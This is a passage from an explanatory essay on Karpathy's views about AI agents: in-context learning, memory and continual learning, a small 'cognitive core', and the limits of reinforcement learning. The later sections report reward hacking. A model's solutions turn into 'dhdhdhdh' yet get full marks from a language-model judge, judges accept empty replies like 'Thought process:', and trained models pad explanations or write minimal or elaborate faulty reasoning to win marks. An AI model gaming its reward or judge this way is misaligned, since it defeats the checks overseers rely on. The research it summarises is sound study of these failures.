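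The models in these experiments differ from a chatbot. The layer that von Oswald and colleagues matched so closely was trained only on regression and lacked softmax, a standard part of attention that turns the scores into proportions. The agreement was weaker when they put softmax back. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected that showing that some weights can perform gradient descent is much easier than showing that pre-training on ordinary text produces them. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an older model from Meta, the hand-built solution would need more than 99.99% of the entries in the matrices that compare tokens to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer zeros.

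They also tested whether the order of the examples matters. Plain gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but a language model's answers change when the examples in its context window are shuffled. This rules out an exact match with plain gradient descent, though not with every variant, since some process the examples a few at a time. In further experiments on LLaMA-7B, showing the model examples shifted its predictions differently from fine-tuning it on the same examples. Shen and colleagues left the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

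Karpathy had said that nobody knows how in-context learning works, and his larger point does not depend on the hypothesis. His answer to Patel requires only that some procedure for learning emerges from pre-training. The more serious difficulty is that a model loses whatever it learns this way when the context window is cleared. Mowshowitz instead attributed the difference between people and models to sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner gets out of each example. He was not convinced that continual learning is a distinct thing.

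### Whether people learn by reinforcement

Karpathy also claimed that people hardly use reinforcement learning for intellectual work. He accepted that it might explain simple motor skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, but not how people solve problems. Mowshowitz disagreed, saying that he makes better predictions about himself and others when he assumes that people do learn intellectual tasks by reinforcement. He added that people improve on pure reinforcement learning by choosing what to practise, and so curating their own training data.

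Neither of them offered an experiment, and part of their dispute is about what "reinforcement learning" means. Someone who gets a proof wrong, works out which step failed and tries something else has responded to a bad result, but whether that counts as reinforcement learning depends on whether the term covers working out what failed. Karpathy did not use the term quite consistently. In an appendix to his October post, he suggested that the nearest equivalent in model training to how people learn from demonstrations is to put a mathematics problem and a worked example in the context window, let the model attempt the problem, and reward it if it succeeds. He called this reinforcement learning, but two weeks later he named problem-solving as something people do not learn through reinforcement learning.

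He was more consistent about very distant rewards. Patel had asked Sutton how anyone could learn from building a start-up when success or failure comes years later. Sutton proposed temporal-difference learning, in which the learner keeps estimating its eventual reward and treats each change in the estimate as feedback. A founder who signs a large customer would learn from the improved prospects immediately. Karpathy did not find this compelling and thought something other than reinforcement learning was involved, but he did not say what.

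The disagreement affects the timeline. If reinforcement is how people learn to reason, the labs' main method already works in at least one kind of general intelligence, and the remaining task is to make it more efficient. If people use something else, researchers have to find out what it is or manage without it.

### From ghosts to uneven abilities

Karpathy returned to the comparison three times over the next six months, and shifted its emphasis from where models come from to what their training rewards. *The space of minds*, published in November 2025, contrasts the pressures that shape animals with those that shape language models. Evolution shaped animals to stay alive in a dangerous world, to compete for status and mates, and to read each other's intentions. Training shapes language models to imitate human text, then to score well on set problems, and increasingly to win approval from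 users, which encourages flattery. Karpathy called this "commercial evolution".

He used the contrast to explain why the models' abilities are so uneven. An animal that fails badly at any one of many tasks may die, so evolution pushes towards broad competence. Nothing comparable happens to a model that cannot count the letters *r* in "strawberry", so the weakness can persist beside great strengths. Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, added that reinforcement learning raises abilities most around problems with checkable answers. He called the result jagged, and said that the same model could be "a genius polymath" and a confused schoolchild. He had lost trust in benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, because they also need checkable answers, so a lab can easily train on similar problems and raise the score without improving much else.

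By April 2026, when he spoke at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia, Karpathy had a more specific explanation for the peaks. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, attributed them to whether a computer can check the task and whether a lab cared enough to train on it. For example, chess improved a great deal between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Karpathy attributed this to someone at OpenAI adding a large amount of chess data, though some people took it as a sign of rising general intelligence. The troughs had changed too. Labs had fixed the strawberry question, and he now preferred to ask whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Leading models that could reorganise a 100,000-line program might still recommend walking, which leaves the car at home.

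Karpathy's account of chess and checkable tasks can be tested, because it implies that a weak ability should improve once a lab trains on it. That prediction follows from how labs train models, so the comparison with ghosts adds little to it. Uneven ability also doesn't separate ghosts from animals very sharply. In his review of 2025, Karpathy included a drawing he liked because it showed human intelligence as jagged too, but in different places.

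One might also expect a ghost to have no drives of its own, such as hunger, fear or curiosity for its own sake. This is plausible as a description of how models originate, since nothing in pre-training corresponds to natural selection for survival, but it is a less reliable guide to how they behave. A model that can imitate any part of its training text can also imitate people who are afraid, ambitious or determined to survive, and Karpathy himself described training as instilling an urge to collect rewards. In the Sequoia talk, he concluded that because models are not animals, shouting at them makes no difference. But people in the training text respond to being shouted at, so a model that imitates them might respond too.

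### Whether the comparison supports ten years

When asked at Sequoia why the idea mattered, Karpathy said he did not know whether it had "direct practical power". He called it a little philosophical, and a reminder to be suspicious of the models and learn from experience where they work.

The contrast between ghosts and animals is even less useful for predicting when capable agents will arrive. In his original post, Karpathy wrote that models might become more like animals, or might stay permanently different and still change the world. He suggested that ghosts might be to animals as planes are to birds, and aircraft designers did not have to build a bird first. Others have drawn quite different conclusions from the same contrast. Sutton concluded that language models will not lead to capable agents at all. According to Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he has co-founded a company,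 Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Khire (2026), in *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy*, also thinks that animals learn far better than current models, needing fewer examples and applying what they learn more widely, but sees this as a reason for optimism. Khire argues that if brains can learn this way, better algorithms must be possible, and finding one could make progress very fast.

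The comparison bears on the timeline mainly because Karpathy's standard for a working agent is a human employee. Most jobs mix tasks that a model does superbly with others that it does badly, and an employer may still need the employee for the latter. A jagged system can take over the job only when its weakest necessary ability is good enough. This supports a longer wait than one would guess from the models' best results.

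How much longer capable agents will take depends on how quickly the labs can fix the models' weaknesses. Karpathy later said that many of these exist because no lab has trained on the task. In 2026 he also said that almost everything could be made checkable to some extent, even writing, with a panel of models as judges. Weaknesses caused by a lack of training could disappear within a few product releases. Lasting memory was harder, because more practice problems alone would not provide it.

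## Memory and learning on the job

Karpathy thought that language models remember too little of their own experience, which prevents them from growing into a job as an employee does. He also thought that they remember too much of the internet and that this makes them reason worse.

### Weights, context, notes and learning

Suppose a coding agent works for a company whose database records local time, although most databases record universal time. The model's weights hold general knowledge about databases from pre-training, including the usual practice. On Monday a programmer tells the agent about the exception. That instruction enters the context window, and the agent follows it until the session ends. The harness can also save the instruction as a note. It either keeps the note in a file that it loads at the start of every session or puts it in a larger store that it searches for entries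 relevant to the task, a method called retrieval. On Tuesday the note returns to the context window, and the agent gets the times right again.

An employee would learn more from the same conversation. After two or three such surprises, she would check the conventions of any old table before using it and know which colleague to ask. Continual learning is this lasting improvement from experience. The term doesn't specify whether the information is kept in weights, context windows or notes, so people can agree that agents need continual learning but disagree about whether notes can provide it or the weights have to change.

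Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* that text in the context window takes up limited space and that the model has to process it again every time. Information in the weights doesn't need this processing, but *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, describes it as less transparent and harder to edit safely. For example, a company can correct a mistake in a file of notes, but it can't find the same mistake by looking through a model's weights.

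### What Patel's calculation measures

Patel wondered why models seem to learn so much better from their context windows than from pre-training, if both involve something like gradient descent. He suggested that the reason might be how much storage each token gets, and cited the 35-million-fold difference for Llama 3. The model's 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, hold 1.12 trillion bits, or about 0.075 bits for each of the 15 trillion training tokens.

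The other figure comes from the attention cache, also called the KV cache. As a transformer reads, each layer computes two sets of numbers for every token and keeps them. The keys let later tokens judge whether this one is relevant to them, and the values are what it contributes if so. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3 has 80 layers, each with eight keys and eight values per token. Every key or value consists of 128 numbers of two bytes each, so one token takes up

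80 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

or 320 kilobytes. That is about 2.6 million bits, some 35 million times 0.075.

The ratio of 35 million shows how much more room a model has for the details of what it is currently reading, but it does not measure how much the model has learned. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to specify any one of them. The model computes everything in the cache from the tokens it reads and its fixed weights, so each token can add at most 17 bits of new information. That is about 230 times the room per token in the weights, which is still a large difference but far smaller than 35 million.

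The size of the cache also depends on engineering choices. Each layer of this model has 64 attention heads, units that search the earlier text in parallel, and every group of eight heads shares one key and one value per token. In older transformers, each head had its own key and value, which would have made the cache, and Patel's ratio, eight times larger for the same text.

### Sleep and personal weights

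Karpathy said that while awake he builds up something like a context window, and that during sleep his brain distils part of it into its own weights. He thought the important difference between people and language models was that models have no such phase. He imagined one in which a model would go back over what had happened, analyse it "obsessively", generate practice material from it and train on the result. Each person might then have their own version of the model, perhaps in the form of a LoRA.

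LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation, a cheap way of fine-tuning a large network. A layer normally multiplies its input *h* by a large matrix of weights *W*. LoRA leaves *W* alone and trains two much thinner matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product is added to it, so the output becomes *Wh* + *BAh*. If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million weights. With a rank of 16, *A* has 16 rows and *B* has 16 columns, and the two together contain about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. A company could run one copy of the model for everyone and load a small file for each customer. (Karpathy described a LoRA as a small subset of changed weights. Strictly, it can shift every entry of *W*, but only in the limited patterns that two thin matrices can produce.)

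Distillation usually means training one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In Karpathy's proposal, the teacher could be the model with the day's events in its context window, and the student could be the same model without those events. If training succeeds, the student answers as though the events were in its context window.

Labs cannot simply run ordinary training every night. Gradient descent on new examples changes weights that also support older abilities, and after many rounds those abilities can deteriorate badly, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Repeating pre-training with the new material mixed in avoids this but costs far too much to do often, as *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) explains. Adapters do not remove the problem. *ProtoAda* (2026), which covers models trained on a series of tasks with images,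 warns that two tasks with similar inputs but different answer formats can corrupt each other if they share a LoRA adapter. A model that trains on its own practice material also risks collapse, Karpathy's word for the narrow range of models' outputs.

As well as discussing sleep, Karpathy compared models with regions of the brain when Patel asked which part of human intelligence they had most failed to replicate. He likened the transformer to the cortex, because both can learn from almost any kind of input. He recalled experiments in which scientists rewired the connections between sight and hearing in animals, and the animals learned to cope. Written-out reasoning seemed to him a little like the work of the prefrontal cortex, and reinforcement learning like that of the basal ganglia. He could find no obvious counterpart to the hippocampus, to the amygdala with its emotions and instincts,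 or to various ancient clusters of cells. He thought the cerebellum might not be needed.

Mowshowitz complained that this answered the wrong question, since he wanted to know which capabilities were missing, not which brain parts. Karpathy himself was unsure that anyone should build an analogue of the brain. The anatomy is of little use for forecasting, because nobody knows which brain parts, such as the amygdala, an AI would need an equivalent of to do a job like accounting. The hippocampus is the exception, since neuroscientists have a fair idea of what it does. According to Behrouz and colleagues, it records the day's experiences quickly and in detail, and during deep sleep the brain turns them into more general knowledge in the cortex.

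### Whether the weights have to change

Patel told Karpathy that he had heard others argue that continual learning might emerge without anyone designing it, just as in-context learning emerged from pre-training. In this argument, if reinforcement learning covered a long series of sessions and rewarded the model for its results in the later ones, a model that kept good notes or fine-tuned itself would get more reward, and training would reinforce that behavior. Karpathy was not convinced, because a model with an empty context window always starts from the same point.

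His answer is strongest for a model that cannot save files. An agent that can save them does not start each session from quite the same point, and training could teach it what to save. The greater difficulty is that a reward on Friday does very little to show which of Monday's many actions contributed to it. Mowshowitz agreed that continual learning would not emerge automatically from 2025 methods, but he expected other methods to produce it and thought that people had done "remarkably little" to develop them.

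He also doubted that memory had to go into the weights. Citing Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, he argued that in theory one can put everything into the context window, and that with some effort one can do much better. With Llama 3's design, however, a context of about 430,000 tokens would need as much memory as the model's weights. If an employee reads, hears and writes 50,000 tokens a day, to take a round number, a working year comes to about 12 million tokens, which would need a cache of about four terabytes.

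Later designs process long contexts with less computation. Karpathy mentioned DeepSeek v3.2, a newly released Chinese model that uses sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. He still expected models to need some form of distillation, because people evidently have it. This reason is weak given that he had just warned against modelling AI on animals. Retrieval also saves space in the context, since the agent loads only the notes it needs, but it works only if the agent recorded the right information in an earlier session and the search finds it.

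Mowshowitz attributed the gap between models and people to sample efficiency rather than missing memory. One way to separate the two explanations is to give a model all the information it needs and see whether it does the job. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a benchmark that comes close to this. An agent deals with simulated bank customers and must leave the bank's database in exactly the right state without being told the bank's policies beforehand. Leading models succeeded in about 25% of attempts. When the testers put the essential documents in the prompt, the best models still reached only about 40%. Finding the right information was therefore part of the difficulty, but a larger part remained when the models already had it. This fits Mowshowitz's suspicion that memory is not the main problem, although using a policy document correctly is a different skill from learning quickly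 from examples.

### Distilling experience into weights in 2026

Thirteen months after the interview, *Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested a process very close to the one Karpathy had outlined. After each session between a user and an assistant, a language model extracts the main facts and turns them into questions and answers. Some questions ask for the same fact in different words. Others contain a false statement that the model should correct, or ask about something the user never mentioned, in which case the model should say it does not know. The system then trains a LoRA for that user. The student answers each question with nothing else in its context window. The teacher, which has the facts in its context, scores every token of the answer, and training moves the student towards the teacher.

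Fang and colleagues tried this on a model with nine billion weights, using the long conversation histories of eight users from the HaluMem benchmark. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions asked soon after the relevant session.

| Memory method | All 1,438 questions | Facts that had changed | Facts never recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history in the context window, cut to fit | 51.3 | 18.1 | 69.3 |
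| Notes with retrieval | 47.8 | 26.6 | 89.1 |
| LoRA with ordinary fine-tuning | 36.9 | 3.2 | 88.8 |
| LoRA with distillation | 59.9 | 29.8 | 81.7 |
| LoRA with distillation, checked against notes | 66.1 | 35.1 | 99.4 |

The distilled LoRA initially did better than the text-based methods, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same material did much worse. Retrieval was ahead of the LoRA after roughly 20 sessions, and when the researchers repeated the questions 80 sessions later, the LoRA's score had fallen to 32.4%, compared with 40.1% for retrieval. The LoRA also produced made-up details, such as salaries and body weights, for users who had never given them. A search through notes can return nothing, which shows that the answer is missing, but a model answering from its weights always produces something. The best system therefore generated an answer with the LoRA, checked it against the notes,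 and generated a new one from the notes if they did not support it.

The advantage also shrank as the model grew. Distillation beat the strongest text-based method by 9.4 percentage points with a four-billion-weight model, but by only 1.2 points with a 27-billion-weight model. Frontier models are much larger, so they may gain little from distillation. Fang and colleagues also estimate that a memory in the weights becomes cheaper than retrieval only after about 100,000 questions, far more than one person is likely to ask. They suggest using the weights for knowledge that thousands of users share. That would be useful, but Karpathy imagined a personal network. Finally, HaluMem tests recall of facts, whereas an employee with a year's experience has also become better at the work.

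Behrouz and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, came closer to testing skills. Their system has some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. During "sleep", it activates unused weights in the slower layers and distils recent knowledge into them. In a second stage, "dreaming", the model writes practice material for itself and learns to produce the kind that improves its performance. In one experiment, models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea. Neither language was in their pre-training. A model that relied on its context window did much worse after studying both in sequence than after studying only one. With three stages of consolidation, the new system nearly matched its results for a single language.

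Another experiment is relevant to Karpathy's belief that a learner has to work through material, not merely read it. The base model correctly answered 31.9% of questions about a passage without seeing it. Fine-tuning on the passage raised this to 33.4%. The full system reached 48.9%, but only 35.7% without dreaming. All these models were small by the standards of 2026, with at most eight billion weights in the memory experiments, and nobody has published a comparable result for a frontier model.

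Some research that uses the word "sleep" has a more modest aim. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) uses extra computation to refine the attention cache, so that a model gets more out of the text already in its context window. This addresses the gap Mowshowitz considered more important, but does not by itself carry anything over to the next session.

### Tests of learning across sessions

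Agents in commercial use still kept their memories almost entirely as text, according to Fang and colleagues. Arca, a wealth-management company that Latent Space's *Agents Prompt People* profiled in October 2026, is an example. Its tasks can take up to ten days, with many interruptions and handovers. The agents add to a lasting record for each client of what has happened, what comes next and who is responsible, while human advisers make the final decisions and move the money. The record makes it possible to pick up a job where someone left it, but it does not require the agent to get better at the job.

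Whether agents improve with experience became a research topic of its own. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists five benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 that test learning from earlier tasks, and adds another. One of the five, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), compares each system with a copy of itself that starts every problem afresh. For example, a system that scores 40 out of 100 without past experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure labels, and its score depends on how few searches it needs. Halfway through, the names and formats change, so the agent also has to discard some of what it has learned.

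The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, achieved 25.4% of the possible gain using the simplest method in the comparison. Mem0, a system that extracts memories and retrieves them later, did no better than the full history when both used GPT-5.4, and a "playbook" of lessons gained 8.6% at more than three times the cost. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model than Sonnet 4.6, gained less, at 19.5%. Agents often kept early mistaken beliefs despite feedback. Asawa and colleagues tested only models from spring 2026 or earlier, and they did not test methods that update weights.

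Another benchmark, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), divides professional tasks into five levels, each drawing on experience from the earlier ones. The best of 17 systems cleared 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. These figures are harder to interpret as evidence about learning, since an agent can also fail a level because the work is too difficult.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) reported much better results with newer models. It used 20 text-based games whose hidden rules a model could not know from pre-training. In one, a player wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, and working hard does not help. Agents played each game five or ten times. When Claude Opus 5 lost its record of each round before the next began, its scores fell slightly over time. When it ran in Claude Code, which let it keep and consult its experience,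 its scores rose by 27 points out of 100 between the first rounds and the last. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so context and notes were enough to produce substantial learning, at least over a few rounds.

The same researchers had 21 to 30 students play each game. The best student's highest score in each game averaged 84.3, compared with 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. This is a demanding comparison, because probably no single student was the best at every game. Averaged over all rounds, the agent led 62.3 to 53.5. People tried more varied strategies and recovered more often from a bad round, while agents tended to repeat whatever had partly worked.

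Summaries of past experience sometimes did harm. In one run, after a single recipe failed, a system that rewrote its own instructions added a rule against many untried recipes, including one that would have succeeded. With the Chinese model Kimi K3, keeping the raw record worked better than any method that condensed it, but with Opus 5 some of those methods worked better than the raw record. Karpathy's proposal carries a similar risk because distillation also condenses experience, and a wrong conclusion in a model's weights would be harder to notice and remove than one in a file.

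A year in a job involves far more learning than ten rounds of a game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), Patel still held that models lacked basic learning abilities and that this limited their usefulness. He said GPT-6 could solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics, but "it can't be my video editor". He also said that one of the key differences between people and AI was how quickly people master an unfamiliar video game. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that this gap had become small for short text games, though they do not cover visual games.

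Patel had just forecast superintelligence by 2030 and did not conclude that capable agents were far off. He argued that AI research has many measurable goals, so systems that are good at little else may become good at it and find better learning algorithms. Those algorithms would then apply to every kind of work. If he is right, agents could acquire continual learning suddenly, and its absence in 2026 would be weak evidence about how long it will take to arrive.

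### The cognitive core

Karpathy also complained about what models remember from the internet, which is a different kind of memory. He said people memorise badly, and that this helps them because it forces them to look for general patterns. A language model can repeat a random string of characters after training on it once or twice. When coding agents kept trying to make nanochat more conventional, he blamed this memorised text.

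His remedy, the cognitive core, would recognize when it did not know something and look it up. Karpathy guessed that a billion weights might be enough, though he estimated that the best models had about a trillion. He thought that in 20 years people could have a very productive conversation with a billion-weight model. He believed that today's models are so large mainly because their training data is so bad. A random document from a lab's pre-training set is usually "total garbage", he said, such as a list of stock symbols, and most of a model's capacity goes into storing this material. Better models could clean up the data, and a small model could then learn from a larger one by distillation.

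Patel was surprised that the guess was so high. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion weights, was already much better than the original GPT-4, which he put at more than a trillion. If models could shrink by a factor of a hundred in a couple of years, he asked, why couldn't the core work with tens of millions of weights or fewer? The trend doesn't show how small the core could be, because it can't continue indefinitely. Another ten years at that rate would reduce gpt-oss-20b to two weights. Karpathy replied that a model probably needs at least a billion weights to do anything interesting, as well as some basic knowledge, since nobody can think well while constantly looking things up.

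Mowshowitz doubted that intelligence and knowledge could be separated, and predicted that the whole hypothesis would prove wrong. He accepted that a model that stores less knowledge is cheaper to run, but he considered knowledge essential to thinking, especially more original thinking. He could remember entire tournaments of the card game *Magic*, and noted that star athletes can often describe every detail of old games. These examples show that expertise and detailed memory often go together, but experts may also remember more because they understand what they see. His stronger argument was that labs could easily filter the garbage out of their training data, so if they leave it in, it is presumably useful.

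### Attempts to separate reasoning from knowledge

The core is possible only if reasoning and memorised facts can be separated inside a network. Some evidence suggests that models process them differently. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) discusses a 2025 finding by Hong and colleagues that a single direction in a model's internal activity (one pattern across its many numbers) distinguishes questions that require reasoning from those that require recall. The newer paper starts from this finding and examines whether the direction stays the same after further training. But the existence of such a direction does not show that one can remove the facts and leave the reasoning intact.

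Peng, Fang and Sun (2026), in *Digital Metabolism*, tried to remove some facts directly. They trained a model with half a billion weights until it could recall fewer than 7% of a chosen set of facts. The altered model began to write out its reasoning step by step on school mathematics problems without being asked. The researchers interpret this as a shift from recall to reasoning, which Karpathy would hope for, but writing out the steps doesn't necessarily mean that the model solves more problems. The researchers also targeted only particular facts, so the model kept most of what it knew.

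Other researchers build the separation in from the start. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), a small "anchor" model learns reasoning and common knowledge, while rarer facts go into a large bank of additional weights. The system fetches only a small part of that bank for each document. This resembles the version of the core that Karpathy settled on under Patel's questioning, which keeps basic knowledge and leaves obscure facts elsewhere. Mowshowitz could accept much of this design too, because the combined system still has the knowledge available.

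*HRM-Text* (2026) gives the most direct support for a small core. Its compact model was trained on only 40 billion distinct tokens, less than 0.3% of the number used for Llama 3, and still did well on standard mathematics tests. The paper proposes, as future work, combining such a model with an outside store of facts. Much of the training text was already in the form of tasks, which is good preparation for a mathematics test. Varied conversation and ordinary office work depend much more on the broad knowledge that Karpathy wanted to leave out, and none of these experiments tested a model on either.

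The ten-year estimate does not depend much on whether a cognitive core, a small model that can reason but has memorized few facts, proves workable. Such a core would make agents cheaper and perhaps better on unusual problems, but employers have no reason to care how many facts an agent has memorized if it does the work. A core also would not learn from experience any better than a large model does. Because it would know less, it would rely even more on notes and retrieval, and agents in 2026 still had trouble recording the right lessons and discarding wrong ones.

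## Learning from rewards and from self-generated text

Labs teach models to solve problems mainly by reinforcement learning. Karpathy told Patel that it "is terrible" but that everything before it was much worse, and Mowshowitz compared it to democracy in this respect. The older method, imitation, needs an expert to write out a good solution for the model to copy, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the result.

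### What one correct answer does to every token

Karpathy gave the example of a model that attempts a maths problem 100 times and gets it right three times. He objected that training reinforces everything in those three attempts, including any wrong turns.

Researchers call this method policy gradient, the policy being the model's way of choosing its next token. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, give the standard formula. The weights move in the direction of

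the average over all attempts of *R* × Σₜ ∇ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, earlier tokens).

Here *x* is the problem, *y*ₜ is token number *t* of the attempt, and π is the probability the model gave that token. ∇ is the change in the weights that would raise the logarithm of this probability fastest. *R* is the reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *R* is the same for every token, so in a 10,000-token attempt the decisive step and a pointless detour get the same multiplier.

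In practice, labs subtract a baseline from the reward. GRPO, a widely used variant from the Chinese company DeepSeek, subtracts the average reward of the group of attempts. In Karpathy's example the average is 0.03, so each correct attempt counts for +0.97 and each failure for −0.03. Karpathy left out this step, which changes how much wrong turns are reinforced. Suppose a wrong turn appears in two of the three successes and 65 of the 97 failures. Its total reinforcement is 2 × 0.97 − 65 × 0.03 = −0.01, which is almost zero. A useful step that appears in all three successes and only ten failures gets 3 × 0.97 − 10 × 0.03 = 2.61.

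But with only three successes, luck plays a large part. A useless habit found in a third of all attempts has a 1 in 27 chance of appearing in all three successes, and would then get a push of about 1.95. A long attempt contains many such habits, so most batches reward a few of them. The next batch rewards different ones by chance, and over many batches the errors largely cancel. The noise therefore mainly increases the number of attempts the model needs, rather than teaching it the wrong habits. Some wrong turns are also worth reinforcing, because a model that notices a mistake and corrects it is practising a skill that the finished solutions in its pre-training text seldom show.

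### How much a single result can convey

Karpathy described reinforcement learning as "sucking supervision through a straw". Information theory gives the width of the straw. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, finding out whether it succeeded conveys on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

At a success rate of 3%, the formula gives 0.152 + 0.043, or about 0.19 bits per attempt. All 100 attempts together convey at most 19 bits, whether each is ten tokens long or 10,000. Patel, who published the formula in an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, noted that the information peaks at one bit when the model succeeds half the time. If the answer is a single token, telling the model the answer would convey −log₂ 0.03, or about 5.1 bits.

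The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar comparison eight days before the interview came out, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimated that for most of pre-training a model gains up to about three bits from each token. Reasoning models trained on attempts of more than 10,000 tokens gain less than one bit per attempt, and agents working on million-token tasks gain less than one bit per million tokens. For projects that last months, as an employee's can, Ord quoted the writer Steve Newman's remark that one bit a month is a slow way to make progress.

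### Why so few bits go so far

These figures are upper limits on what a model can learn, and Ord warned that some bits are worth much more than others. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* describes training a model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which can convey at most 320,000 bits. The lab reasoned from this limit that even the smallest LoRA adapter for that model, with about three million weights, should have room for everything the model could learn. Training the adapter worked as well as training all eight billion weights of the full network. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one of the first openly published reasoning models, received at most 5.3 million bits of reward, about 660 kilobytes.

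Morris and colleagues went much further and trained just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. With reinforcement learning, this raised a seven-billion-weight model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Training the same 13 numbers by imitation reached only 83%. They argue that a model imitating a written solution has to store all its features because it can't tell which ones matter. Rewards make this possible, because useful features correlate with success over many attempts and the rest cancel out.

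Much of the gain may come from learning what kind of output the test expects, since the untrained model scores 88% on GSM8K under a different test set-up in the same paper. Morris and colleagues also mention evidence that this model family's pre-training data included similar problems. A tiny adjustment is far more likely to bring out an existing ability than to create one.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers a similar explanation. Pre-training supplies far more information than a reward does, but most of it is about which word comes next in text unrelated to the task, while all the information in a reward is about success. The essay concedes that reinforcement learning can change a model only a little, so it needs a strong base model and could never teach a language from scratch. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that even picking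 the best of eight finished training runs, which conveys at most three bits of information, can make a large difference to the score.

Karpathy's straw metaphor therefore helps explain why the gains from reinforcement learning are narrow, but it is a poor measure of how much the method can achieve on a particular task. Ord suspected that models would improve greatly in the subjects labs trained them on and much less elsewhere. Patel asked how a model could win coding competitions and still leave obvious bugs in a program. He suggested that a reward for the outcome does not distinguish a general method from a shortcut that happens to work. The model tries the shortcut more often, so training reinforces it more, until the general method hardly ever appears.

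### Rewards for each step

Patel asked why labs did not reward each step instead of only the final answer. Karpathy answered that this method, called process supervision, is hard to automate. A program can compare a final answer with the correct one, but there is no such test for a partial solution. DeepSeek had tried process rewards and given them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes DeepSeek's reasons: a step in general reasoning is hard to define, an intermediate step is hard to judge, and a model that learns from another model's judgements will exploit that model's mistakes.

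Process rewards can work well when the judgements are exact. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had a model with four billion weights explain why a set of security rules allows or blocks an action, citing the features of the situation that decided it. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can identify every valid reason in each. The researchers trained the model for 150 steps with different rewards and measured the true quality of its explanations on rules it had never seen. The model scored 0.731 before this training.

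| What training rewarded | Final reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Citing exactly the right reasons | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Citing enough to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Citing the right reasons, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Giving the right decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The two flawed process rewards failed because the model learned to pad its explanations. In one case it cited eight features when only three had determined the decision. The reward for the decision alone failed because the model already decided correctly almost every time. In 137 of the 150 steps, all its attempts earned the same reward, so subtracting the average left nothing to learn from.

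### Nonsense that earned full marks

For most work outside mathematics and code, no program can check which reasons are valid, so labs use a language model as the judge. Karpathy thought this might work for 10 or 20 steps of training but not for 100 or 1,000. A judge with billions of weights will give absurdly high marks to some strange texts it never saw in training, and reinforcement learning is very effective at finding them.

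Karpathy recalled a training run in which the reward suddenly jumped to its maximum, as though the model had solved all of mathematics. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", but the judge scored them at 100%. Developers can add that string to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but the new judge will have other weak spots. Karpathy said there were infinitely many, although he thought they might get harder to find.

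Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, had described a very similar failure three months earlier. Their model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, a 72-billion-weight model that had been given the correct answer, kept accepting them. They then tried ten such empty replies on other judges. Some large open models accepted "Thought process:" more than 60% of the time, and GPT-4o accepted a single colon on up to 35% of the questions in one test.

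Judges that mark each step have the same weakness. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 1.5 billion weights on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, using only the marks of such a judge. The marks rose above 0.9 while fewer than 4% of the answers were correct, and the researchers attributed 43% of the increase to style. The model learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning for one judge, and for another, which looked for the first error, it learned to write so little that there were no errors to find. The problems were far too hard for a model this small, so high marks were much easier to get than correct answers. A stronger model would have more chance of getting high marks by solving the problems.

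Researchers still disagreed in late 2026 about how much a faulty judge matters. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), some found that training still works with a checker that is wrong up to 20% of the time, while others found that training amplifies small flaws. The experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues suggests that both can be right. Random errors, which favour no particular behaviour, slowed learning. Judges did harm when they overrated something the model could easily do more of. A language-model judge caused no damage in their test, so exploitation within 150 steps is not inevitable, at least for a narrow task.

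### More robust judges

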